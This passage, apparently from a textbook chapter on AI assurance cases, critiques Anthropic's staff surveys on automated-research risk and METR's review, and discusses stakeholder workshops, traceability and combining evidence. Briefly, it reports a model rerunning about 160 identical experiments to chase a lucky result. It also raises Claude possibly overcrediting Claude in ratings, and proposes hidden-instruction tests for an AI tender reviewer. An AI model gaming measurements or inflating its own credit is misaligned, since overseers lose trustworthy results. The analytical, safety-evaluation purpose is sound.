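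Separate answers help because colleagues who talk come to share mistakes. The design effect, used earlier for clustered test cases, gives a rough measure of how much information is lost. If the errors of 16 colleagues have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.5, and the group is about as informative as two people with unrelated errors (16 / 8.5 = 1.9). A group of 130 with the same correlation is still only about as informative as two. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, then answer again. They can learn from each other without deferring to the most senior person, but a mistake they all shared at the start will remain.

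Two experts might both call an event "unlikely" when one gives it a 2% chance and the other gives it 45%. Stating the probabilities lets a reader see this difference.

Experts' probabilities can also be scored. The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the expert gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way, while an answer of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but scores over dozens of questions show whose probabilities deserve weight. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who did well on questions whose answers the organisers already knew.

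Nobody can score a forecast without defining the outcome. For the claim that a model could replace an entry-level researcher, a company might define success as finishing eight of ten week-long assignments that it gave to recent recruits, with no more help than the recruits had.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards a model needs to what the model can do. One of its thresholds, AI R&D-4, covered any model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems that do research could speed up technical progress until existing ways of managing risk no longer work.

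Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) can be read as an assurance case. Its top claim is that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development is very low. That claim depends on a narrower one, that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate such work in key fields, using AI research as a proxy for the others. The report supports this narrower claim largely by comparing the model with an entry-level researcher.

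| Evidence | Result | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 21.2 solved on average, with a threshold of 22.5 | Just below the bar, but the bar is for a lower level of autonomy |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near saturation on most tasks | No longer rules anything out |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | 0.613, with a threshold of 0.6 | No longer rules anything out |
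| Staff survey | "None of the participants" thought the model met the threshold | The main support |
| Trend in model improvement | Roughly steady over the past year | Weak, as Anthropic had low confidence in it |

A model that fails the internal tasks probably can't do a researcher's job, but one that passes may still be unable to. Opus 4.6 passed most of them, so the results left open whether it could do the job. The near miss on SWE-bench Verified adds little evidence, because OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in many of that benchmark's harder problems.

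Anthropic's survey asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (software that gives a model instructions, memory and access to tools). Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one included people in infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing, that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. Some of the respondents' experience was with versions that preceded the final model.

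Eleven people said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of the five people in the last two groups had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as that the model probably couldn't manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, so the final result was zero out of 16.

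The staff's comments are arguably better evidence than their votes. They described a model that missed simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Each of these weaknesses could be turned into a test. The votes also required a guess about tools that didn't exist yet, and one result suggests that tools can make a large difference. On a task to speed up low-level code, the model achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to reach 300-fold.

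In the system card, Anthropic calls its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and places Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". It also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models above the threshold, so wrongly placing the model below the threshold would have done less damage. The February Risk Report sounds more confident, partly because it makes a different claim. Automating all of a company's research is much harder than replacing one junior employee, so a developer could be unsure whether a model can replace the employee and still reasonably doubt that it can automate the research. But the Risk Report gives only the survey's final result and omits the first answers.

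### METR's review

METR examined this part of the Risk Report in March and April 2026, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Most of the criticisms in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concern the survey.

The lowest answer available on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. The result of zero out of 16 could therefore support the claim that staff thought a replacement less likely than not, but not that they thought it very unlikely. Having 16 people agree doesn't lower the 50% limit, because they were all estimating the same chance.

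The wording may also have encouraged negative answers. The survey's title included ASL-4, the stricter safety level at stake, and staff read in the first line that their answers were a main input to deciding whether that level applied. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not measure the effect of this wording and rates it a minor issue. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* on the AI blog thezvi, was more worried about groupthink and professional pressure among employees judging their own company's model.

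Anthropic had a fair reason to question people whose own answers were contradictory, but METR points out that employees may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, which gave it no reason to think the pressure was strong. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied a more capable model, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable. If two of the other eleven had also misread the question, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have checked all 16 sets of answers for contradictions and published the results from before and after the follow-up.

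One of the five never said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR reports more accurately that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

METR also doubts that staff can judge such things well, because developers in its own trial misjudged whether AI sped up their work. It is especially sceptical when people who haven't used a model for long have to estimate the most it could achieve with better tools.

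Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, Anthropic treats AI research as an early warning for other fields, but never argues that automation would reach AI research before, say, weapons research. METR thinks it probably would, but wants evidence, such as comparisons of models with human experts in each field. Second, the danger Anthropic describes doesn't require full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate dramatically.

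Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of people using Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. In its announcement of the review in May, METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

METR's independence was limited because its non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic veto publication. METR hopes to remove that veto from future reviews. Anthropic made no redactions to this one, and the criticisms appeared in full.

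### A true conclusion without adequate support

An assurance case should give people a reason to believe a safety claim before the outcome is known. A hospital that never tests its triage tool may happen to be right that the tool is safe, but patients and regulators would have no reason to believe it.

The survey could have produced much the same result if Opus 4.6 had been close to the threshold. Some staff would have said that it could already do the job, as two did. Others would have put the chance at 40% and chosen the lowest answer. Conversations with the positive respondents might then have reduced the number of positive answers to zero. The survey was therefore weak evidence that the model was far from the threshold, even though METR concluded that the risk was very low.

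An unsupported conclusion can also be true of one model but false of the next, and a developer that keeps using the same method will learn of the change only if the method can detect it. Public use helped settle the question for Opus 4.6, but only after Anthropic had released the model. A company has no such evidence for a model it uses only internally, and that model might automate a great deal of research before outsiders noticed.

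Most of the changes METR proposes to the survey would be easy to make. It recommends adding an answer such as "below 1%" or letting staff give any percentage, using neutral wording, asking more people, and reporting how long each person had used the model. It also wants Anthropic to publish measures that could give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different inputs to research.

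The corrections expected from Anthropic were narrower. METR prepared a second version of its review on the understanding that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and describe the hypothetical improvements to scaffolding as "modest", a word from the survey that the Risk Report had dropped. These changes make the account of the survey more accurate but can't make the survey more informative.

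### The surveys about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar survey about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Survey | Staff | Already a replacement | Replacement at least an even chance within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 16 | 2 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up | 16 | 0 | 0, with one person never answering directly |
| Mythos Preview, no follow-up | 18 | 1 | 4 |

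Anthropic suspected that the Mythos figures would also fall after a conversation but did not hold one, so readers could see the original answers, which is an improvement. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, with a 399-fold speedup on the coding task using the standard scaffold, yet the share of positive first answers hardly changed. With so few respondents, this may be chance, but a survey that gives similar results for two such different models is unlikely to show when one crosses a threshold.

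Anthropic gave the survey less weight this time. It decided that Mythos Preview was below the threshold mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the policy, who had talked to staff and watched how they worked. Anthropic admits that outsiders will find the basis for this judgement hard to assess, and it published several of the model's failures as illustrations. In one, a user asked the model twice to fact-check a tutorial it had written and still found errors. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, many with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

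The examples are good evidence that Mythos Preview sometimes behaves in ways that a competent researcher would not. They don't show how often, because Anthropic looked for them in internal reports of problems. Anthropic also says that several employees had been working on these faults for months, which is a better reason to doubt that three months of new scaffolding would fix them.

Anthropic also considered whether AI was speeding up research without replacing anyone, a possibility METR had found missing from the February argument. Its threshold was two years of progress in one year. An index combining many benchmarks showed its models improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison began. Anthropic attributed this to human research because the people responsible told interviewers that AI had not helped them significantly. In a separate poll, staff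 estimated that Mythos Preview made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this productivity gain would less than double the overall rate of progress, since research also depends on computing power.

These are again mostly reports by staff about their own work, and the calculation depends on what they meant by "productive". When employees said in the first weeks that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, Anthropic investigated each case and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had first appeared or of a different kind. This was a useful check, and it comes close to scoring judgements against outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

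It then polled 130 people about Mythos Preview and published the results with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most respondents did not expect Mythos Preview to fully replace an entry-level researcher. They thought it could probably handle well-defined week-long tasks, and gave it nearly even odds on ambiguous ones.

The larger sample addresses one of METR's minor objections. By the usual formula, the margin of error for a result near 50% falls from about 25 points with 16 randomly chosen people to about 9 with 130. A larger sample does little about mistakes that colleagues share. The separate questions about types of task are the more valuable change, because people asked "can it finish a well-defined week-long task?" can draw on similar work they have seen the model attempt, and the company can check their answers by setting such tasks.

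### From polls to records of work

The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, again rates the model's ability to automate AI research "well below" that of Anthropic's engineers. This claim was better supported than the one in February because Anthropic could cite outside testing by METR with the same result.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research "low", with less confidence than before because its best tests no longer challenged its models. The summary of the February report had rated it "very low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic believed AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

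A claim about how much AI speeds up the company's progress addresses the danger more directly than a claim that AI can replace one junior employee. It is also harder to support, because it depends on how much progress the company would have made without AI, which nobody at Anthropic can observe.

The August report also includes a graded measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. A scale like this can show a model approaching a threshold, which a survey with "below 50%" as its lowest answer cannot. To support a claim that a model is still below the threshold, the developer must also state in advance which score would count as crossing it.

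Outside scrutiny matters more for Model 2 because there would be no months of public use to compensate for gaps in Anthropic's own evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not intend to release the model. Yet thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so.

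In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's own models. Models can rate far more work than 16 or 130 people could describe from memory, and they can apply the same definition every month. But a version of Claude might give Claude too much credit, so the ratings need checking against those of people who know the projects.

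The February figure limits how much of the increase could be due to raters wrongly crediting Claude with work that people led. If they had done so for 10% of that work, the February total would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. The total was below 1%, so the error rate can hardly have been higher than that. If the rate was the same in August, Claude's true share was at least 25%. However, the rate could have risen if Anthropic changed the rating model, or if people and Claude shared more of the work, making it harder to tell who led.

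The 26% is good evidence for a claim about how Anthropic divides its work, provided the ratings hold up and the company defines "led" clearly. It doesn't show how much faster research goes. Suppose the share refers to the time the work used to take. If Claude's part now took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people have to supervise Claude. The estimate also can't show whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher, since the 26% may consist of similar tasks taken from many people's jobs.

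## Workshops as evidence about stakeholders' concerns

The triage tool's assurance case includes the claim that its explanations address patients' worries about software helping to rank them. In a workshop, patients can raise worries that the hospital's staff hadn't thought of. Those worries would not appear in the results of a survey that asked patients to rate ten possible worries listed by staff.

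The Alan Turing Institute held workshops in 2022 about digital mental health technologies, such as therapy apps and chatbots. According to the institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance*, users pointed out a problem with apps that monitor how much people use them. Someone who stops opening the app may be deeply depressed, or may be busy with good things in the real world, so a developer that treated falling usage as a sign of either recovery or depression would misjudge some users. A questionnaire about privacy and accuracy would probably not have revealed this problem.

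Workshops also reveal the reasons behind people's views. One participant disliked online therapy but had accepted it because "the waiting list was two years". In a survey of what people use, the same person would have appeared to choose it willingly.

### Why a workshop cannot show how common a view is

Organisers usually choose participants for variety, so the group's makeup differs from the population's. If a hospital invites two deaf patients to a workshop of ten, it will probably hear about problems that deaf patients have, but it can't conclude that a fifth of all patients have them. Participants also influence each other, and someone who stays silent may or may not agree. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Applying Trustworthy Assurance*, a university administrator says that a few students can sway a decision because "they just have to be loud".

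A small group can still be good at finding concerns. If a share p of patients have a concern, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen participants has it is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 patients are chosen at random for a workshop, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them has a concern shared by 10% of patients, but only a 33% chance for a concern shared by 2%. The chance that someone raises the concern is lower, because people don't mention everything that worries them. Inviting people from the groups most likely to have a rare concern makes it more likely to come up. A workshop can therefore support the claim that patients have raised a particular concern, but not the claim that they have no others.

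*Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022), the full report on the Turing project, lists "generalisable results" among the things it does not offer. In a short survey of the project's professional participants, 13 of 15 agreed that assurance cases would help to identify ethical risks. The Institute warns that this sample is too small to compare developers with regulators. The survey's breakdown by group is also unreliable, because the group counts add up to 13 for that question and 17 for the next, although the tables show 15 responses to each.

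### Choosing participants and prompts

A team can choose participants by listing the groups that the system affects in different ways and recruiting from each. The Alan Turing Institute's *Appendix* on the project's methods describes four groups.

| Group | Number | How the project found them | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| University administrators | 10 | Invitations to student services staff at highly ranked universities | One-hour interviews |
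| Students | 25 | Open call with 45 applicants | Online workshops |
| Regulators, policymakers, developers and researchers | 30 | 39 personal invitations, based on people's roles | Two mixed workshops |
| Users and carers | 20 | Recruitment by the McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity | One workshop in person, one online |

The Institute acknowledges selection bias among the administrators and the invited professionals. The eligibility rules for the fourth group may matter more, because participants had to have used the technology or cared for someone who did. This excluded most people who had avoided it altogether or had no device to run it on. Distrust and digital exclusion were among the main concerns in these workshops, but the people most affected by them were the least likely to take part.

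Prompts should give people something specific to discuss without suggesting what to object to. The Turing team wrote four fictional case studies:

- a peer support platform that alerts professionals when someone seems to be at risk
- a service that blocks apps such as gambling when it detects problematic use
- a system that analyses a patient's speech and advises the psychiatrist
- virtual reality therapy

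Each came with discussion questions, details of the data and a list of people whom the system might affect.

The team already had its own framework of ethical principles, covering sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data. It did not show the framework to participants before asking which values mattered to them, because it wanted their own answers. Most answers fitted the framework, but the professionals also mentioned choice, self-determination and autonomy, which had no clear place in it. This gap is a more credible finding because the organisers had not suggested it.

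In another exercise, users read claims by a fictional development team and said whether each one reassured them and what evidence they would expect to see. A hospital could ask patients the same questions about the claims in its draft assurance case. If a claim would not reassure patients even if it were true, the hospital can replace it before spending money on evidence for it.

### Recording, coding and stopping

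The Turing team recorded the sessions with students, administrators and professionals, corrected the automatic transcripts and then deleted the recordings. It did not record the users, who were discussing their mental health, and relied on notes and minutes instead. Not being recorded may have made the users more candid, but nobody can check their exact words.

Researchers then code the material, labelling each remark by topic and grouping the labels into themes. Two members of the team coded the administrators' interviews independently before comparing results, so that one person's expectations would not determine the themes. It is less clear who analysed the user workshops, because the findings chapter describes the themes as developed with users and the charity, while the appendix describes the Turing team identifying them from the notes. An assurance case should state whether participants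 checked the themes, because a researcher can misunderstand a remark without noticing.

A common rule is to keep holding sessions until new ones produce no new themes. Qualitative researchers call this point saturation, which is unrelated to benchmark saturation. A hospital might decide in advance to stop after two sessions in a row without a new theme. But saturation applies only to the kinds of people the hospital has invited. Five daytime sessions with retired volunteers could stop producing new themes without the hospital hearing from anyone who works nights. The Turing project held only two workshops with users, so a third might well have raised something new.

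A workshop report should include disagreements, even when only one person objected, and should present each group's values separately where their interests differ. The university administrators' values included "value for money" and avoiding harm to the institution, while students mentioned privacy, anonymity and autonomy. A combined list of "stakeholder values" would have hidden a conflict that a university has to resolve when it buys an app.

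An assurance case should cite a dated workshop report that explains who attended, how the team recruited them, what they saw and were asked, which version of the system they discussed, and how the team analysed their answers. An agenda is not enough, because it is evidence only of what the organisers intended. For example, the TEA-DT project's *TEA-DT Workshops (June 18-20th)*, the plan for a later Turing series about digital twins (computer models of real objects or systems), gives timings and tasks for teams to draft and review assurance cases. It doesn't record who came or what they said.

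### How concerns became claims about fairness and explainability

The users' concerns fell into four themes: distrust, accountability, the need for explanations to make informed choices, and fairness. The Turing team used the findings to write two argument patterns, which are reusable templates for assurance cases. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* presents one pattern for fairness and one for explainability. It leaves the choice of evidence to developers and regulators, so the last column of the table suggests evidence a developer might use.

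| Concern in the workshops | What the pattern includes | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the technology, and whose interests does it serve? | Explainability: a statement of funding and conflicts of interest | The statement, with accounts or contracts to check it against |
| Legally protected characteristics leave out class and access to technology | Fairness: attention to disadvantages such as poor housing and unemployment | Results for people in those circumstances |
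| People differ in what they count as good mental health | Fairness: claims about autonomy and equitable impact | A user study that measures progress towards goals people set themselves |

Some of these links are easy to follow. For example, one user asked "Who holds the purse strings?", and the Institute attributes the funding statement to users' comments. But the explainability pattern also draws on earlier regulatory guidance and an existing pattern for interpretable machine learning, so a developer cannot assume that every item came from the workshops.

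A concern can also change when it is written into a pattern. Users feared that digital services would make face-to-face care harder to get. The Institute's description of the fairness pattern instead discusses people who can't use a digital service and have to settle for something worse. Both are problems of access, but a developer could solve the Institute's problem by giving everyone the digital service, which might make face-to-face care even harder to get.

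The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*, a summary on the British government's website, describes the patterns as "co-developed" after the stakeholder events. This overstates the users' role. They raised concerns and assessed sample claims, and the Turing team later extracted the attributes for the patterns from the notes.

The professionals did draft parts of assurance cases themselves, and one group's draft shows that participants can be right about what might go wrong without knowing how to test for it. The group worried that psychiatrists, especially junior ones, would defer to the software even when their own judgement was better. As evidence that a developer had dealt with this, it proposed support from a senior mentor and a positive self-evaluation by the psychiatrist. The concern is a good one, but the self-evaluation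 is weak evidence, since people who defer too much may not realise it. A user study in which the software is sometimes wrong would be better evidence.

### A second project, without patients

*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that held three more workshops in 2023, with regulators and policymakers, practitioners who build or manage technology, and researchers. Three members of the team coded the results independently and then agreed on themes. Practitioners reported that companies often think about ethics only after someone has identified a specific risk or harm. Researchers found it hard to write claims about fairness itself instead of good project management, and warned that evidence that satisfies one stakeholder may not satisfy another.

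These findings are useful for designing an assurance method, but they are not evidence of patients' concerns, because patients were not one of the groups. A hospital that cited the project as "stakeholder engagement" would have to specify which stakeholders took part.

The same project drafted a fairness case for a research tool that measures scar tissue in heart scans. The draft organises its claims by attributes of fairness that the team had developed in earlier work with stakeholders. One claim is that the tool's images help patients take part in decisions about their care. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence for this and suggest gathering it through surveys, focus groups and comparisons of different images.

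Another claim is that the interface is intuitive. The developers wrote the operating instructions with clinicians, which Burr and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient. They also want formal usability tests with a representative sample of users. Clinicians who helped write the instructions already know how the tool works, so their approval wouldn't show that a newcomer could use it.

### Consulted, identified and met

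The heart-scan example involves a distinction that assurance cases often lose. "We worked with patients on this" can mean three different things.

| Claim | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The team consulted patients | A dated record of who took part, how the team chose them, and which decisions were still open | The session took place after the team had fixed the design |
| The team identified patients' concerns | A sound method, participants from each affected group, and a full list of themes and objections | The team heard only from confident patients, or left out awkward remarks |
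| The design meets those concerns | For each concern, a change or an existing feature, and a test of whether it works | The team changed something, but the problem remains |

The evidence for the third claim usually comes from outside the workshop. If patients fear that the triage tool will misread regional slang, the hospital needs test scores on messages that contain such slang. If they fear that nobody will explain a low urgency level, the hospital needs to observe whether staff explain it.

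Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how much the claims can differ. The city designed this algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. In late 2021, it presented the plan to its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. According to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council considered the use of factors such as year of birth discriminatory, thought the use of personal data disproportionate, and was concerned about the lack of democratic control. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop.

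The city removed age and some other variables, then continued. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the first model, tested that May, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though nationality was not among its inputs. The developers adjusted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But after a 2023 pilot with real applications, the city could not determine whether the model discriminated, and it abandoned the project.

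Amsterdam could support the first two claims well, because the council had given its objections in writing while the design could still change. The third claim was only partly true. Removing age addressed one complaint, but addressing the broader concern about discrimination required a bias test, and the final test was inconclusive. Changing the variables could not address the objection that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when, by the council's figure, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

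### Consultation without change

Critics of consultation argue that it can make a system look legitimate without affecting its design. An organisation can hold a workshop, publicise it and still build what it had already planned, so participants may lend their credibility to a system they opposed. One policymaker in the Turing workshops complained that many equality impact assessments are "little more than a tickbox exercise".

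Amsterdam's consultation changed the model's inputs, but the council had no power to stop the project, which ended about 20 months after the council had advised the city to stop it. The city says citizen participation played a "crucial role". The record supports this for the choice of variables, but the council's influence on the decision to stop is harder to establish, because that decision followed the pilot and an outside expert's recommendation.

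One way to answer the critics is to keep a record that links each concern to a requirement and then to a test, so that anyone can see what the developer did about it. Zhou and Chen (2025) propose such a system in *E-LENS* and call it "user requirements-oriented" assurance. It adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use to trace accidents back to the actions that could cause them. The table follows one of their examples about explanations.

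| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | The system cannot explain its choice in a way that all users understand |
| Hazard | The explanation is wrong |
| Unethical AI action | The system provides the wrong explanation |
| Possible cause | The explanation method used the wrong parameters |
| Constraint | The system must not provide the wrong explanation |
| Design recommendation | Provide the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what influenced the output |
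| Requirement | Display the faithfulness |
| Verification | Algorithmic evaluation |

Most of the entries have reference numbers, so a reviewer can trace a requirement back to the loss it should prevent. The supplier submits evidence, and an ethics validator and a regulator send it back until they are satisfied. This is better than a paragraph about "extensive engagement" because a reviewer can see when a test is missing.

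The example also shows how a concern can disappear from a complete trace. The loss is about explanations that users cannot understand, but the hazards linked to it cover only missing or wrong explanations, and none of the resulting requirements calls for a comprehension test. A system could therefore pass while displaying a correct explanation that no user understands. It could also pass with a low faithfulness score, because the requirement is only to show the score.

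A more basic weakness is that Zhou and Chen set out requirements without describing any workshops, interviews or surveys with users. They define AI users as people who rely on AI to inform their decisions, which in their case study of software that shortlists job applicants would mean recruiters. The applicants, who have the most to lose, would fall under "Visitors/General public", which their model of what stakeholders need from each other leaves out. The case study reports no test results, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that the procedure makes hiring software fairer.

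E-LENS therefore answers only part of the criticism, because it can show what happened to a requirement but not whether the requirement reflects anyone's concern. A hospital could fix this by starting each trace with a workshop participant's remark, quoted verbatim, and recording the concerns it rejects. The entries below are invented.

| Patients' concern | Decision | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
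| "It won't know the words we use round here" | Accept | Accuracy on messages with local words is at most two points lower than on other messages | Benchmark of messages written by local patients |
| "If it says I'm not urgent, I'll think I have to stay at home" | Accept | The screen explains when to seek help again | User study of what people do when their symptoms get worse |
| "A computer shouldn't be ranking ill people at all" | Reject | None | None, but the hospital publishes the objection and its reasons |

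Passing the tests would show that the tool meets the hospital's requirements. To find out whether the requirements capture what patients meant, the hospital should take the table and the results back to the people who raised the concerns. They may reply that two percentage points is too much, or that they would never read the advice on the screen.

The rejected concern needs to stay in the table. Without it, every concern listed would lead to a passed test, and a regulator could not tell that some patients had opposed the tool altogether.

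## Combining kinds of evidence in one argument

Most goal claims cover several properties, so most assurance cases need several kinds of evidence. Lee and colleagues test their scheme on a government pilot that shows how a team can base a broad claim on a good result for only one of the properties it covers.

### An AI reviewer for government tenders

When companies bid for a government contract, two officials traditionally score each bid independently on criteria such as compliance, value for money and risk. If their scores differ, they discuss the bid or bring in a third person. In the pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the officials. It received each bid with the policy documents and scoring rules, and produced an assessment with reasons. The team didn't train it on past tenders, because a model that had learned from earlier decisions might agree with the officials by imitating them.

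Nobody had a set of correct scores to test the AI against. Lee and colleagues therefore make a comparative claim, that replacing one official with the AI leaves the evaluation no less safe, fair or reliable than before. The comparator is a pair of human reviewers, and the difference between the two processes is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = R(AI + human) − R(human + human)

R stands for nine kinds of risk: performance, reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, compliance, cost and resilience.

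Pairs of human reviewers and pairs that included the AI assessed the same 200 synthetic tenders. The average inconsistency was 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the pairs that included the AI. Lee and colleagues report with 95% confidence that inconsistency in the pairs that included the AI is below a threshold of 5%. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the AI reviewer, and recommend that it keep monitoring agreement and fairness.

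| Part of the claim | Published evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Inconsistency of 2.8%, against 3.0% for two people | Partial: shows agreement, not good scoring |
| Fair | The team measured "fairness deviation" but gives no figure | None |
| Safe | No figures for security, privacy or compliance | None |
| True of real tenders | Results on 200 synthetic tenders | Weak, unless the team shows that they resemble real bids |

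Even for reliability, agreement is an ambiguous measure. Two reviewers can agree on a bad score, for example because both overrate long, fluent bids. In the old process, disagreement also made officials look at a bid again. An AI that made the same mistakes as the human reviewer would reduce inconsistency but let more errors through.

The threshold is also ambiguous. Lee and colleagues introduce the 5% as a limit on the inconsistency that the AI adds, but then compare it with the total. As a limit on the increase, it would allow inconsistency to rise from 3.0% to 8.0%. The choice between these readings can decide whether the limit is met. If the 200 tenders were as informative as 200 yes-or-no results, the upper 95% bound would be about 5.4% for the total, which is over the limit, and about 2.6 points for the increase, which is within it. This is only a rough check, because the measure can't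 be a simple count of tenders on which the reviewers disagreed (2.8% of 200 is 5.6).

Lee and colleagues' own template for claims without correct answers calls for three groups of measures: consistency, performance on controlled tasks, and contests in which people or AI agents try to make the system fail. The tender case gives figures only for consistency, although the team could have tested much of the rest. Nobody can say whether a bid deserves 71 or 74, but the team could check whether a reviewer notices a missing insurance certificate. It could also test fairness by submitting the same bid under the names of a large company and a small one, and security by hiding an instruction to the AI in the text of a bid.

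The published results support a narrower claim, that on these synthetic tenders an AI and a person were about as consistent with each other as two people were. That is a good reason to continue the pilot with two human reviewers still scoring every bid, but not to remove one of them.

### Rules for combining evidence

Each property claim needs its own evidence. In a fairness case, Kaas and colleagues suggest using meeting records to show that a suitably diverse team helped design the system, and calculated measures to show that it meets a statistical standard of fairness. A diverse team can still build a model that fails the statistical test, and passing the test doesn't show that anyone consulted the people the model affects.

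A strong result for one claim cannot make up for a missing or weak one for another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act physically, applies this rule to capability and safety. A high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures, while a robot that refuses every task is useless. Composite scores make the rule easy to break, and Lee and colleagues recommend combining the three groups of measures in their template into one index. Suppose the AI reviewer scores 98 for consistency, 95 for spotting errors and 50 for resisting hidden instructions. Its average of 81 would pass a threshold of 80, even though half of the hidden instructions worked. Setting a separate minimum for each measure avoids this.

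Two sources of evidence that share a flaw support a claim less strongly than two independent ones. Suppose a good triage tool has a 90% chance of passing each of two tests, and a bad one has a 20% chance. If the tests are independent, a bad tool has only a 4% chance of passing both.

Now suppose that the same nurses supplied the answers for both tests and the records on which the supplier trained the tool. A bad tool then has, say, a 10% chance of having learned the nurses' mistakes, in which case it passes both tests. If its overall chance of passing each test is still 20%, it must have about an 11% chance of passing each one when it hasn't learned the mistakes. Its chance of passing both is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11², or about 11%.

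| Result | Probability if the tool is good | Probability if it is bad | New probability that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Passes two independent tests | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Passes two tests with the shared flaw | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |

The second test still helps, but by about half as much. Using different kinds of evidence does not automatically solve the problem. If the same nurses decided the correct answers for a benchmark and a user study, a mistake they made affects both. A team can look for shared flaws by listing the people, data, answer keys and software versions that each pair of sources of evidence has in common.

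### Records from deployed systems

Tests and trials are used to predict what will happen when people use a system. Field data, such as logs, incident reports and complaints, are well suited to checking claims about outcomes because they record what happened.

However, records are not necessarily evidence for a given claim. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, created 64 synthetic sets of records from AI agents and tested whether they were enough to establish facts such as who had acted and on what authority. A rule that accepted any set containing an activity log overstated what the records showed in 75% of cases. Solozobov also defined the correct answers, so that percentage may not apply to real systems, but the distinction between records and evidence does. A log might show that the triage tool rated a patient "not urgent" at 3 a.m. without showing whether the rating was right.

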